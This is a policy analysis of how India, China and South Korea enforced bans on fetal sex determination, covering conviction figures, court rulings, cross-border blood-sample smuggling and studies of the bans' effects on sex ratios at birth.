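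ThePrint's *145 doctors have lost licences since 1994 ban on pre-natal sex selection* reports later figures, which the health minister gave at a 2023 meeting of the board that supervises the Act. The minister said convictions had risen from 271 in 2015 to 713 and put the total number of cases at 3,563, more than a thousand below the 2020 figure. A running total can't fall, so the two case totals must count different things. The conviction counts, by contrast, rise steadily, and earlier ones from Scroll.in and Medical Dialogues fit the same series. The latest count of seized equipment is in Medical Dialogues' *Altogether 425 court cases registered in last three years under PCPNDT Act* (2023).

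| Figures up to | Court cases | Pending | Convictions | Licences suspended | Ultrasound machines sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | 3,503 | 2,371 | 416 | – | – |
| December 2017 | 3,986 | – | 449 | – | 2,007 |
| March 2020 | 4,641 | 3,107 | 607 | 142 | – |
| Mid-2023 | unclear | – | 713 | 145 | 3,521 |

Between March 2020 and mid-2023, convictions rose by 106 but licence suspensions by only three. Some of the people convicted may not have been doctors, and medical councils may act late. Even so, licence suspension, the penalty a doctor has most reason to fear, has followed only about one conviction in five overall.

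Courts decided about 400 cases under the ban in the three years to March 2020. At that pace, the pending cases alone would take 23 years to clear.

States registered 615 cases over roughly three years, according to the newest official figures, in Lok Sabha's *Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act* (2024), an answer from February 2024. Rajasthan had 158, Uttar Pradesh 96, Haryana 95 and Bihar 70, while eleven states and territories reported between one and eight each. The states reported 82 convictions in total, though three of them counted over five years. Rajasthan reported three convictions and Bihar none. Many of the convictions will have come from older cases, so dividing convictions by cases would not give a conviction rate. In October 2025 the health ministry credited stronger enforcement with a better balance of girls and boys at birth, according to Press Information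 Bureau's *National-Level Sensitization Meeting Convened by Ministry of Health and Family Welfare* (2025).

### The odds of a conviction

How much these numbers should worry a doctor who is willing to reveal the sex of a fetus depends on the number of sex-selective abortions, which nobody counts directly. Researchers infer it from the shortage of girls in birth data, and the result varies with the natural sex ratio they assume and how complete the records are. Estimates range from about 50,000 to about 450,000 a year. A Lancet study that members of parliament cited in Lok Sabha's *PNDT Act* (2017) put the total at 12 million over three decades, or 400,000 a year, near the top of that range.

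The low estimate implies 1.35 million abortions over the 27 years from 1996 to 2023, or about 1,900 for each of the 713 convictions. The high estimate implies 12.15 million, or about 17,000 per conviction.

The risk of conviction for any single disclosure is lower still. About half of illegal scans show a boy and lead to no abortion, so there must be at least two disclosures for each abortion. That implies one conviction for every 3,800 disclosures on the low estimate and one for every 34,000 on the high one. Even if every conviction brought the maximum sentence for a first offence, the expected penalty for one disclosure on the low estimate would be about seven hours in prison and a fine of less than three rupees.

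The risk of conviction adds up for a doctor who routinely reveals fetal sex. Ten disclosures a week for ten years comes to about 5,000. If convictions fell on disclosures at random, the doctor's chance of at least one conviction would be about 73% on the low estimate and 14% on the high one. The Act could therefore be a serious threat to the busiest offenders or only a minor business risk, depending on which estimate is more accurate, and demographers have not settled that.

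States registered 238 cases for communicating the sex of a fetus in the three years to March 2020, about a fifth of new cases. Cases under the Act also cover other breaches, such as clinics failing to register, for which the authorities had brought 294 cases by March 2017, 74 of them in Maharashtra. *Hi-Tech Beats Sex Selection Ban* (Devraj, 2009) reports that a Mumbai magistrate convicted two doctors in November 2009 for advertising sex selection. If only a fifth of convictions were for disclosure, the low estimate would give one disclosure conviction for about every 9,000 abortions. But that may understate the Act's effect on people who reveal the sex, since a faulty form is sometimes the only offence that officials can prove against them.

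Other facts make the Act look stronger than its average conviction rate does. Courts reached 442 convictions in the eight years after 2015, compared with 271 in the first nineteen years. At the later pace, there would be one conviction for about every 900 abortions on the low estimate and every 8,100 on the high one, although the pace has slowed since 2020. Officials had also sealed about five ultrasound machines for every conviction. A clinic loses income from the day its machine is sealed, rather than after a verdict years later, but sealing also penalizes doctors who have not revealed a fetus's sex.

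### What the forms can show

Disclosing the sex of a fetus leaves almost no evidence. The scan is legal and medically justified, so the offence consists of a word or gesture in a private room. The couple wanted the information and have no reason to complain. An inspector who arrives the next day finds the same machine and paperwork whether or not the doctor revealed the sex.

The law addresses this problem by requiring clinics to keep a record called Form F. In a 2019 case brought by the country's federation of obstetricians, the Supreme Court called such records "often the only source" for checking that a clinic does not determine sex, according to ThePrint. A clinic deserves a closer look if it scans many women without recording why, or if its forms do not match its patients. However, a doctor who reveals the sex still passes the inspection if every box is filled in correctly.

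Some doctors have doubted the accuracy of the forms. For *A Study on Doctors' Perspective on PNDT Act* (2009), Dhaduk, Parmar and colleagues questioned 34 obstetricians and radiologists in Jamnagar, Gujarat, in 2006. Nineteen said they completed the forms truthfully, one said the information was entirely false, and fourteen were not sure. Twenty-nine complained of excessive clerical work, and thirty-three said patients or their families asked for the sex of the fetus. The sample is small and old, and another 17 doctors in the city declined to take part, but it is striking that so many would not vouch for records on which the law depends.

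Hunter and colleagues found similar problems in Maharashtra. They interviewed 43 people with detailed knowledge of private healthcare between 2017 and 2019 and held group discussions with people who had taken part in the events. By these accounts, inspections concentrate on procedure and follow publicity. Officials seized equipment soon after the 2001 and 2011 censuses drew attention to the sex ratio, and again after a scandal over two doctors who performed sex-selective abortions in Beed district. The head of a company that sells scan-monitoring technology recalled a video conference after that scandal in which the state's most senior civil servant asked a district how many ultrasound centres it had, was told 220, and told it to seal 20.

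Inspectors suspended machines and licences for years over entries such as "NA" in place of "Not Applicable", or a nameplate without the title "Dr.". A radiologist said that renewing a registration cost Rs 25,000 in official fees and Rs 25,000 in bribes, and that a new applicant had to pay Rs 100,000 in bribes. These are the recollections of people with an interest in the matter, and the study did not measure how common such cases were. If they are typical, officials can use the paperwork rules against honest clinics, while dishonest clinics can avoid penalties by keeping tidy records.

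In June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that defects in Form F, the record clinics must keep, are mere technicalities (Misra 2026, *Deficiencies in Form F NOT mere technical errors*). Officials had inspected a registered ultrasound centre in Maharashtra, seized its machine and suspended its registration in March 2016. The doctor who ran it argued that the blanks and errors in its forms were inadvertent. The judges held that complete records are essential to the Act's purpose and that deficient ones amount to a breach of section 5 or 6. The doctor can still contest the charges at trial. By the time of the 2026 ruling, the doctor had long since recovered the machine and the registration, and the courts had spent ten years deciding only whether the prosecution could go ahead.

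### Portable machines and state borders

Registration and record-keeping rules bind people who run a clinic at a fixed address, but portable ultrasound machines let others do the same work without one. DNA India's *Female foeticide* reported that unregistered machines imported from countries such as China were sold online or at trade fairs for less than Rs 100,000. Buyers included practitioners of traditional medicine and people with no medical training, who ran scans in vans, fields and private houses. The report linked the machines to groups that police in two Maharashtra cities broke up in 2015 and 2016, including one group with four doctors. *Online tech sales fuel sex-selective abortions in India*, by Mishra and Jain, traces covert testing and abortion networks to the same unregulated online sales.

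Illegal sex determination continues. According to the Hindi newspaper Deshbandhu (2026), an operation in Ghaziabad, near Delhi, led to four arrests in July 2026 and exposed a group that used a portable machine inside a moving car. Inspectors cannot check Form F records for tests done this way.

People can also get around the system by crossing a state border, because each state appoints authorities for its own territory. In September 2026, Suvarna Kulkarni, the health officer for Bagalkot district in the southern state of Karnataka, noticed a Facebook video. Nair's *Karnataka* reports that a woman already booked in two earlier cases then allegedly led officials to a village in Maharashtra. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Officials Bust Alleged Foetal Sex Determination Racket in Maharashtra* (2026), pregnant women had been travelling there from Karnataka for illegal scans and, allegedly,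 abortions. If the allegations are true, the two earlier cases did not end the trade.

All of this is simple substitution. The ban stopped some couples from getting the scan at an ordinary clinic, and other sellers offered them the same scan elsewhere. The illegal route is still more trouble than asking one's own doctor, so some couples will have given up. Arrest records can't be used to count them, because they cover only the sellers whom officials caught.

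### Decoys and the courts

Decoy operations are the best remedy for the lack of evidence. Officials send a woman to a suspected clinic as a customer, so that a witness hears the offer or the answer. In June 2026 a woman officer posed as a customer at a hospital in Hyderabad, and its director and receptionist promised her a test (Srinivas, 2026, *Decoy Trap Exposes Illegal Gender Test Network in Vanasthalipuram; 3 Held*). The operation in Bagalkot also used a decoy. In 2023 the health minister praised Haryana, Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu for sting operations and for paying informers. Haryana and Rajasthan account for about 40% of the cases in the 2024 figures, which suggests that active searching finds more offences, but Tamil Nadu reported only seven cases.

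Decoys are hard to use on a large scale because the woman must be pregnant for the scan to go ahead, and each operation tests only one seller. Courts also look closely at who ordered the operation. In 2024 the Supreme Court quashed a prosecution in Haryana because the chairman of the authority had ordered the search alone, when the decision belonged to the whole body. It applied the same rule in February 2026 to a raid that a civil surgeon, the chief government doctor in a district, had authorised alone. The Law Gist's *Supreme Court on Illegal Sting Operation Under PCPNDT Act* (2026) and JurisHour describe that case, in which the judges called the search power drastic and ended the prosecution because the search was defective. The rule protects doctors from a single hostile or corrupt official, but it also requires all the members to agree before a team can act, and they have only a day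 to begin an investigation.

The most far-reaching ruling came on 20 August 2026, in the Brij Pal Singh case, which had also begun with a decoy. In 2017 the head of the Bulandshahr district in Uttar Pradesh received a tip about illegal sex determination and sent a local official to arrange the decoy operation. After a raid on a hospital, the police registered the case and filed charges. High courts had long disagreed over whether the police could do this, and the Supreme Court's judgment lists nine earlier decisions on each side.

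The argument for involving the police rests on section 27, which makes every offence under the Act "cognizable", meaning that officers can normally investigate without a court's permission. The central government argued that excluding them would give offenders "backdoor immunity". The Madras High Court had pointed out in 2022 that the appropriate authorities have no power of arrest, so without the police nobody could stop an offender from carrying on.

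The Supreme Court nevertheless held that only the appropriate authority may investigate. The judges reasoned that a police investigation would end in a charge sheet that no court could use, because a court can act only on a complaint that comes through the authority or after notice to it. They also cited the medical knowledge that such cases need and the risk that police would harass doctors. Police may still help when the authority asks them to. They also keep their full powers over other crimes that come to light in the same case (Bar and Bench, *Police cannot investigate sex determination offences under PCPNDT Act*).

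The judges' reasoning suits cases against doctors who work in registered clinics and keep the required forms, because a health official can judge their conduct better than a constable can. It is less suited to groups that travel by car with a portable machine, because investigators have to trace phones, vehicles and payments. A health officer who finds such a group now has to direct the inquiry and ask the police for help. The Bagalkot operation, which took place after the ruling, shows that this can work when a local official is determined enough.

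In November 2026 the Supreme Court closed a petition for better enforcement that the Voluntary Health Association of Punjab had filed in 2006, pointing to the amendments of the past two decades (Anjum 2026, *Supreme Court Disposes Of 2006 Plea Seeking Better Implementation Of PC&PNDT Act*). The petition had been one of the main ways to put pressure on state governments. It had led to "comprehensive directions" in November 2016, which the court cited in *Union of India v. Indian Radiological and Imaging Association* (2018). Campaigners who want new directions from the court will probably have to start another case.

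## The bans in China and South Korea

India's inspectors mostly check forms. China relied on family-planning workers who already tracked pregnancies, and South Korea relied on its power over doctors' licences. Many parents in both countries learned the sex of the fetus anyway. China still enforces its ban, and in January 2026 customs police caught 37 people suspected of smuggling pregnant women's blood out of the mainland for sex tests. South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the last part of the country's ban in February 2024.

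### Legal abortion and routine scans in China

China banned sex-selective abortion in 1994 and has tightened the rules periodically since 2001, according to *Is banning sex-selection the best approach for reducing prenatal discrimination?* (Das Gupta, 2017). Some accounts, including Sixth Tone's *China Busts Fetal Sex Testing Rings Smuggling Blood Samples*, date the ban to 2001. The rules combine a disclosure ban with a use ban, forbidding anyone to identify the sex of a fetus or to abort it because of its sex, except where a disease linked to the sex chromosomes is involved. An institution that breaks them risks a fine of up to six times its illegal earnings. A 2002 law on population and family planning also forbids people to mistreat baby girls and their mothers, which suggests lawmakers expected some families to punish women for having daughters.

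China's ban on sex-selective abortion covers only one motive for an otherwise legal procedure. *Illegal births and legal abortions* recounts that since 1957 Chinese women have been able to request an abortion in the first ten weeks of pregnancy. In 1979 the government removed most of the remaining restrictions and set an upper limit of 28 weeks, long after a scan can show the sex. Recorded abortions rose from about one for every four births in 1976 to more than one for every two in 1990, while the state was pressing couples to have fewer children. Officials looking for sex-selective abortions had to pick them out from millions of others.

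Doctors also needed ultrasound for ordinary antenatal care. Guo, Das Gupta and Li (2013), in *"Missing Girls" in China and India*, point out that a couple can have the scan in one place and the abortion in another. Neither doctor then has proof of what the couple did, and the doctor who did the scan may only have hinted at the sex.

### The Care for Girls campaign

The Chinese government tried to overcome these problems with manpower. It piloted a programme called Care for Girls in one county in each of 24 provinces from 2003 and extended it nationwide in 2006. The programme gave duties to the family-planning, health, education and police departments and to the Women's Federation, the official women's organisation.

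Local family-planning workers gave special attention to women in their second pregnancy. Most couples allowed a second child already had a daughter, so they faced the most pressure to make sure the next one was a boy. Focusing on them also kept the work manageable, since only about a quarter of births in the 2000 census were second births.

China penalized nearly everyone involved in sex selection. Private clinics faced fines and the loss of their equipment, and people who reported them received rewards. Doctors in public hospitals could lose their jobs, and local officials faced sanctions if their results were poor. Couples caught selecting could lose permission to try again for a second child, which was a severe penalty because China limited births. Officials investigated and punished many cases.

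In the 2010 census, the excess of boys had shrunk among second births and grown among first births. Das Gupta concludes that parents were trying to have a son the first time to avoid the monitoring that came with a second pregnancy. Nobody asked the couples about their motives, and Guo and colleagues had earlier called the link only likely. But the change is hard to explain otherwise, because first births had been close to the natural ratio until then. Couples had shifted sex selection from second pregnancies to first ones, which required no new clinic or technology.

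Das Gupta doubts that any other country could attempt such a campaign. Even China monitored only the quarter of births where sex selection was most likely, and monitoring every pregnancy would have taken far more staff.

### Blood samples and the Hong Kong border

An ultrasound scan requires the woman to be present, but the fetal-DNA blood test requires only a tube of her blood. Dennis Lo, a molecular biologist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, invented the test, and laboratories in the city may legally use it to identify the sex. A mainland woman could therefore stay at home and send her blood to Hong Kong.

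Doctors in Hong Kong feared early on that mainland women were using a fetal sex test to select boys. The South China Morning Post's *Gene lab banned over test for sex* describes how private hospitals stopped working with the only laboratory that then offered the test. The laboratory meant it for families at risk of severe sex-linked disorders.

In 2015 the authorities in Beijing tried to curb fetal sex testing by telling hospitals and clinics to supervise staff who drew blood from pregnant women, ordering more border checks and promising rewards to informers (South China Morning Post, *Beijing steps up crackdown on sex tests for unborn babies*). At the time, agents promised results with over 99% accuracy within a day of receiving a sample. In 2014, customs officers at two Shenzhen crossings seized 215 tubes of blood in one month.

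Smugglers changed how they carried blood samples. Customs officers caught a woman with 203 samples in 2017, and suspects said they earned 100 to 300 yuan for the work, according to China Daily's *Woman caught with 203 blood samples set for gender tests* (2017). In 2019 officers found 142 samples in a 12-year-old girl's school bag (South China Morning Post). Zhang's *Blood samples to identify sex of babies are being hidden in toys* reports that couriers also packed tubes alongside food. Dozens of agents were still advertising openly in 2019 on Weibo, a Chinese social network that censors watch closely (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019).

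Two recent cases were much larger. In December 2025 anti-smuggling officers in Guangdong, the province next to Hong Kong, uncovered rings that had shipped more than 100,000 samples from 23 of China's provincial-level regions. Police detained 26 suspects. The rings had earned over 30 million yuan (about $4.3 million), and the main suspect had made more than 7 million yuan in under five months.

The other case began in March 2025, when officers at the Shenzhen Bay crossing stopped a van that kept crossing the border without passengers. They found 527 tubes inside a loudspeaker in the boot, each with a form requesting a fetal sex test from a laboratory outside the mainland. The news site Ifeng (凤凰网), in *央视曝光：3.8万份孕妇血样，被偷运出境* (2026), carries the state broadcaster CCTV's account of the investigation. Officers compared the packaging and delivery addresses with those from smaller seizures at Shenzhen's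 crossings around the same time. They also followed a second driver, who parked in a remote spot and rode an electric bike between parcel lockers in housing estates. In January 2026 more than 220 officers raided sites in several provinces, broke up four gangs and seized over 2,000 tubes. They learned that more than 38,000 others had already left the mainland. By late November 2026 they had passed the case to prosecutors.

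According to CCTV, a pregnant woman paid 1,500 to 3,500 yuan, roughly $215 to $500. The gang paid a courier 20 to 30 yuan to carry each sample across, and the laboratory charged about 300 yuan for the test. At the lowest price, that left about 1,170 yuan per sample for the agents and their other costs.

Border checks can do little to disrupt such a business. The courier's fee is at most 2% of what the woman pays. Even if stricter checks made couriers ten times as expensive, the cheapest test would cost at most 270 yuan more. Officers seized roughly one in twenty of the samples in this case, and they found most of those only after a year of detective work. The agents, who recruit the women and keep most of the money, have more to lose than the couriers, but they can work from any city.

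### Prosecuting the export of blood

Chinese officials can now seek a harsher penalty than the fine for illegal sex testing. Since March 2021, it has been a crime to illegally carry or mail human genetic material out of the country if this harms public health or the public interest. Serious cases bring up to three years in prison and especially serious ones three to seven years, according to Ifeng's *3.8万余份孕妇血样被偷运出境，国家生物安全遭威胁* (2026).

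This offence is easier to prove than disclosure. A prosecutor can rely on physical evidence, such as a tube of blood in a loudspeaker with a test request attached, and doesn't need to show what anyone told the parents, which is hard when a doctor's hint leaves no trace. The offence also applies before a laboratory has produced any information from the blood. But it doesn't cover scans inside China, and its severity depends on treating the blood as a national resource. Officials increasingly describe the trade in those terms. Guizhou Radio and Television (贵州广播电视台), in *527管血样藏进车载音箱，3.8万份血样走私出境* (2026), cites a warning from the Ministry of State Security in October 2026 that foreign organisations were collecting blood under the guise of medical tests. The same commentary blames poor screening of parcels and online platforms that let agents advertise.

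Hong Kong's rules are much weaker. Importing blood requires written permission only if there is reason to suspect that it contains an infectious agent, and the maximum penalty is a HK$5,000 fine and two months in prison. Laboratory staff may not carry out tests for medical diagnosis or treatment without a referral from a doctor or another specified health professional. The Hong Kong Department of Health's *DH follows up on suspected illegal importation of blood samples* reports that in January 2026 the department referred two laboratories to the technologists' disciplinary board under this rule. The department had also found false claims of official accreditation in their advertising. The rule on tests may not fit the trade well, because a laboratory might argue that a test done only to learn the sex isn't medical.

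When Hong Kong lawmakers examined a 2015 bill against advertising sex selection, legislator Helena Wong asked whether it would cover mainland advertisements for services in Hong Kong, such as maternal blood tests, according to Legislative Council minutes. Agents could recruit customers in one jurisdiction and have the tests done in the other, so each government could control only part of the business.

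### South Korea's 1987 ban

South Korea amended its Medical Service Act in November 1987 to stop medical professionals from telling parents the sex of a fetus. A doctor who broke the ban on sex testing faced up to three years in prison or a fine of up to $10,000, and could also temporarily lose their licence. The law did not punish parents for asking, which the Korean Medical Association called unfair in a statement to the Constitutional Court in 2023.

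Abortion itself was also a crime in South Korea, unlike in India or China. A 1973 law made exceptions for rape, incest, some birth defects and certain medical conditions. Even so, a survey of health facilities suggests there were about 79 abortions for every 100 live births in 2005, which is probably an underestimate. A couple who learned they were expecting a girl could usually find a doctor willing to end the pregnancy.

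In 1990, South Korea's health ministry suspended the licences of eight doctors convicted of sex testing, and newspapers and broadcasters covered the case widely. Enforcement increased again in 1994. Eight suspensions were few compared with the number of abortions in those years, but they gave doctors with lucrative practices reason to take notice. Das Gupta argues that a small country with a tightly regulated health sector can enforce such a ban far more easily than India or China. Nobody has rigorously measured how much the suspensions deterred other doctors, and attitudes to daughters were changing at the same time.

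### The 2008 ruling and the 32-week limit

South Korea's Constitutional Court first ruled on the ban on 31 July 2008, after complaints from a father whose obstetrician had refused to tell him the sex of the fetus and from an obstetrician whose licence the authorities had suspended for disclosing fetal sex.

In *Case on the Prohibition of Revealing the Sex of a Fetus* (2008), eight of the nine justices of the Constitutional Court of Korea found the total ban unconstitutional, though they disagreed about why. Five accepted its aims of protecting fetal life and correcting the imbalance between boys and girls, but objected to extending it into the later part of pregnancy, when they considered abortion impossible. In that period, they reasoned, the ban only interfered with doctors' freedom to practise and parents' right to obtain information without obstruction. To avoid leaving a gap in the law,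 the court declared the ban "nonconforming" instead of void, which gave the legislature a chance to rewrite it.

Three justices would have struck it down completely. They argued that the criminal law already punished abortion to protect the fetus, so the state had no legitimate reason to punish disclosure for the same purpose. This is the clearest statement in any of the three countries of the view that the law should punish the harmful act rather than the sharing of information. The argument was weak in practice because the abortion law they relied on was stopping very few abortions.

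Only Justice Lee Dong-heub defended the whole ban, arguing that sex-selective abortion remained possible late in pregnancy. He would have dismissed the father's complaint because he thought the ban could not have violated the father's rights.

Under the five justices' reasoning, the length of a disclosure ban depends on how long parents can act on the information. In August 2008 a ruling-party legislator, Lee Ju-young, proposed allowing disclosure after 28 weeks, when the court had thought an abortion unlikely (The Korea Times (2008)). The legislature instead set the limit at 32 weeks in an amendment passed on 31 December 2009. Telling parents the sex during the first 32 weeks remained illegal until February 2024, although Das Gupta's paper describes the ban as lifted in 2008.

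Doctors mostly ignored the new limit or worked around it with hints, such as saying they saw nothing between the legs or telling parents to buy pink shoes. Daum News' *Why are Koreans not told their baby's sex?* describes women asking in online groups which doctors would tell them, changing doctors, or ordering blood-test kits from abroad. Korean laboratories did not give the sex from a blood test even to the woman's own doctor, so hints usually relied on ultrasound and could be wrong. After a hint at 16 weeks, one woman went shopping for things for a girl, but learned five weeks later that she was having a boy.

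### The 2024 ruling

South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled seven to two in April 2019 that criminalizing abortion was unconstitutional, and abortion ceased to be a crime on 1 January 2021, according to JURIST's *South Korea doctors jailed for performing abortion at 36 weeks* (2026). A doctor could then commit a crime by telling a woman the sex of her fetus but not by performing an ordinary abortion for her, which the country's association of obstetricians called a contradiction.

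Expectant parents, several of them lawyers, brought a new complaint in 2022. The court ruled in their favour by six votes to three on 28 February 2024 (*Fetus gender test ban before 32 weeks of pregnancy ruled unconstitutional*, The Korea Times, 2024). Kim Myeong-hoon (김명훈) gives the fullest account of the reasoning in a Korean legal newspaper.

The majority of six justices accepted that the ban had once been reasonable. When the imbalance between boys and girls was severe, the criminal law on abortion could not prevent sex-selective abortions on its own, so the state could treat disclosing the sex of the fetus as a step towards abortion. The majority held that disclosure was no longer linked to abortion in this way. Women's status had risen, the preference for sons had clearly declined, and by 2014 the sex ratio at birth was within the natural range even for third and later children. A 2021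 government survey of abortion also found no meaningful connection between the sex of the fetus and the decision to abort.

The justices also considered how the ban worked in practice. Many parents learned the sex before 32 weeks, yet the prosecutor general told the court that there had been no referrals or indictments under the ban in ten years. The justices called it a dead letter. Because the sex ratio had become normal even though doctors were telling parents the sex, they credited the change to people's values and concluded that the ban was not protecting fetuses. This is a good argument about the decade before the ruling, when nobody enforced the ban, but a much weaker one about the early 1990s, when eight doctors had lost their licences and many more families wanted sons.

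The majority concluded that the ban was unsuited to protecting fetal life and restricted parents' right to access information about their child more than necessary. The court described this as a right to learn the sex without obstruction. The right limits what the state may forbid, but nothing in the reported reasoning obliges a doctor to offer a test.

Chief Justice Lee Jong-seok and Justices Lee Eun-ae and Kim Hyung-du agreed that the 32-week limit went too far, but they opposed abolishing the ban. They thought sex-selective abortion was still possible and objected to removing a protection without replacing it. The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Rules Medical Law Unconstitutional for Prohibiting Fetal Gender Disclosure* explains that they would have kept the provision in force temporarily while the legislature moved the date earlier, taking account of the pending reform of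 the abortion law. That approach depended on a legislature that had not yet replaced the abortion law struck down in 2019. In 2026 a Korean court still described the rules on abortion as a legislative vacuum.

The ruling took effect at once. On 2 December 2024 the National Assembly deleted the invalidated provision from the statute by 280 votes to none, with six abstentions (The Asia Business Daily's *Pink?*).

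### Enforcement capacity and borders

South Korea had fewer providers to supervise and could threaten all of them with the loss of their licences. China had far more clinics, including illegal ones with portable scanners, and tried to compensate by monitoring pregnant women. South Korea brought no cases for ten years, but this was not for lack of capacity. Officials had largely lost interest in enforcing the ban because most parents no longer wanted to know the sex in order to abort girls. In China, about 112 boys were still born for every 100 girls in 2024, so the argument that persuaded the Korean court would fail there for now.

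Foreign tests also mattered more in China than in South Korea. Koreans could order foreign kits, but they could get a hint from their own doctor for free. In China, the blood test gave an answer weeks earlier than a scan, but domestic clinics that offered it risked a fine or closure. More effective control of these clinics gave couples more reason to pay for a test elsewhere, and Hong Kong's laboratories were a short drive from Shenzhen.

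South Korea still bans sex selection in IVF. Under the Bioethics and Safety Act of 2005, a court can fine medical staff who carry it out as much as 30 million won (about $21,600) or send them to prison for a maximum of two years. Doctors also tend to leave the sex out of embryo test results unless they find signs of a hereditary disease. But no Korean law stops couples from having the treatment abroad. Korea JoongAng Daily's *'I decided my child's sex over the phone'* (2025) describes a woman who already had a daughter and paid a Bangkok clinic about $14,200 for IVF with a male embryo, roughly ten times the price of an ordinary cycle at home. The clinic emailed her daily updates on the embryos, and she chose the sex by phone. Back in Seoul, she told her doctors only that she had had IVF overseas.

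## What the bans did to births and to girls

India's ban on fetal sex determination is widely thought to have failed. Nandi and Deolalikar (2013), in *Does a Legal Ban on Sex-Selective Abortions Improve Child Sex Ratios?*, quote the country's home secretary, G.K. Pillai, as saying in 2011 that nothing the government had tried in forty years had changed the ratio of young girls to boys. Tabaie (2017), in *Stopping female feticide in India*, also concludes from census figures that the ban failed. But in October 2025 the health ministry credited the law with an improvement. These judgements all rest on how the ratio changed after the ban. Scans became cheaper and families smaller in the same years, so the trend alone can't show how many girls would have been born without the law. Several economists have tried to estimate that number for India.

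### Sex ratios before and after the bans

The table gives boys per 100 girls, with India's original figures (girls per 1,000 boys) in brackets. The Chinese figures, except the last, come from censuses, and the South Korean figures come from registered births. India's census figures cover children aged six and under, so they depend on deaths as well as births. The natural ratio at those ages is about 103 to 105. India's figures at birth come from the Sample Registration System, the Registrar General's continuous survey of births and deaths.

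| Period | India, ages 0–6 | India, at birth | China, at birth | South Korea, at birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–82 | 104 (962) | – | 108 | 107 |
| 1990–91 | 106 (945) | – | 111 | 117 |
| 2000–01 | 108 (927) | – | 117 | 110 |
| 2010–11 | 109 (914) | – | 118 | 107 |
| 2016–20 | – | 111 (899) | 111 | 105 |
| 2022–24 | – | 109 (918) | 112 | 105 |

In all three countries, the sex ratio became more skewed toward boys after the ban. South Korea's rose for three years after its 1987 ban, China's was higher in 2010 than in 2000 despite a 1994 ban, and India's child sex ratio was worse at both censuses after its ban took effect in 1996. Only South Korea's ratio has returned to the natural level.

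India's sex ratio at birth has improved recently, and the latest figure is 918 girls per 1,000 boys for 2022–24, according to the Office of the Registrar General's *Sample Registration System (SRS)-Statistical Report 2024* (2026). The previous year's report gave 917 for 2021–23, which IANS's *India's sex ratio at birth improved with 917 females per 1,000 males* describes as a rise of 18 points since 2016–18. (IANS prints the earlier figure as 819, but an 18-point rise implies 899.) Given a natural ratio of about 952, 5.6% of the expected girls were missing in 2016–18 and 3.6% in 2022–24, so the shortage shrank by about a third in six years. The gains were largest among second and later births, where sex selection has been most common, according to NDTV's *India Sees Rise In Girl Births In Areas Where Preference For Sons* (2026). The Supreme Court acknowledged the improvement in June 2026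 but said that sex selection continues, as Shrivastava (2026) reports in *'Patriarchal Preference For Male Child Continues'*.

The sex ratio at birth varies widely between states. In 2022–24 Kerala had 974 girls per 1,000 boys (103 boys per 100 girls) and Uttarakhand had 872 (115). Maharashtra, which banned sex determination six years before Parliament did, had 899 (111), and NDTV ranks it among the five worst large states and territories. Couples there have 1.4 children on average, so many will not have a son unless they select for one.

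Sex ratios from different Indian sources shouldn't be combined into one trend. Business Standard cites a national ratio of 933 girls per 1,000 boys for 2022–23, which the government gave parliament, and 929 from a household survey in 2019–21. Haryana's ratio was 910 in 2024 according to registered births, but 885 in 2022–24 according to the Registrar General's survey. A government could report a 25-point gain by switching from the survey to registered births.

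### Newly covered states compared with Maharashtra

Nandi and Deolalikar's study is the best-known attempt to estimate what would have happened without the Act. Maharashtra had its own ban from 1988, so the national law changed little there when it took effect in 1996. In most other states, it was the first significant ban. If the law worked, the child sex ratio should have improved more, or worsened less, in those states than in Maharashtra between the 1991 and 2001 censuses.

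This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. The two economists matched more than half a million villages and about 1,450 towns across the two censuses. They adjusted for changes in literacy, caste composition, population, irrigation and, for villages, facilities such as schools, clinics and roads. The table shows the changes in girls per 1,000 boys.

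| Places compared | Change in Maharashtra | Change in newly covered states | Difference | Estimated effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villages right next to the state border | −20.3 | −13.5 | 6.8 | 13.1, not significant |
| Villages a little further from the border | −26.6 | −6.8 | 19.8 | 19.9, weakly significant |
| All villages in Maharashtra and neighbouring states | −28.4 | −7.5 | 20.9 | 21.7 |
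| All villages in the large states | −28.4 | −8.8 | 19.6 | 13.7 to 23.3 |
| All towns in the large states | −40.9 | −28.7 | 12.2 | 13.9 |

The ratio of girls to boys fell almost everywhere, but it fell much less where the law was new. Nandi and Deolalikar conclude that the Act kept the ratio 14 to 26 girls per 1,000 boys higher than it would otherwise have been, which is equivalent to 1.5 to 3 fewer boys per 100 girls. In towns, the effect was statistically significant only in the largest sample.

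They attribute the weak result at the border to couples crossing it for scans. Until 1996, a couple in a Maharashtra border village could get a legal scan in the next state, so the earlier ban never bound them fully. When the national law ended legal scans there too, both sides of the border would have gained girls, leaving little difference to measure. This explanation is plausible, but the villages nearest the border are also the most alike, so a sceptic would expect them to give the most trustworthy comparison.

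To express the effect as a number of girls, Nandi and Deolalikar used 13.7 extra girls per 1,000 boys, the lowest of their statistically significant village estimates. They calculated 81,500 extra girls in villages and 24,500 in towns, for a minimum of 106,000. This total looks about ten times too small, possibly because of a misplaced decimal point. The 2001 census counted roughly 85 million boys aged six or under, about 78 million of them outside Maharashtra, and 13.7 extra girls for every 1,000 of those 78 million boys comes to about 1.07 million. "At least" 106,000 is still true, but the estimate behind it implies far more, so the figure is poor evidence that the law achieved little.

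The larger uncertainty is whether, without the national law, the ratio would have changed equally fast in Maharashtra and elsewhere, as the method assumes. Maharashtra is richer and more urban than most of its neighbours, so scanning may have spread faster there in the 1990s. If so, Maharashtra's steep fall would be wrongly counted as a benefit of the new law in other states. Nandi and Deolalikar checked earlier trends in census and survey data and admit that the evidence "is not fully conclusive". Other features of the design push the estimate down. Some children counted in 1991 were born before Maharashtra's ban, for example, and the national law may have improved enforcement there too.

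### Studies that found no change

*Missing Girls in India* (Sahni, Verma and colleagues, 2008) examined more than a century of delivery records from a Delhi hospital. In 1995, the year before the Act took effect, the hospital recorded 117 boys born for every 100 girls. In 2005 the ratio was 116, a change well within the range of chance. Among second children whose older sibling was a girl, the ratio was much higher and also barely changed, from 164 to 159.

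These were births at one hospital in the capital, when about two-thirds of Indian women gave birth at home. But an analysis by Subramanian and Selvaraj of five rounds of a national survey, cited by Nandi and Deolalikar, also found no significant difference in the odds of having a boy before and after 1996. Tabaie writes that by 2006, 22 of India's 35 states and territories had not reported a single violation.

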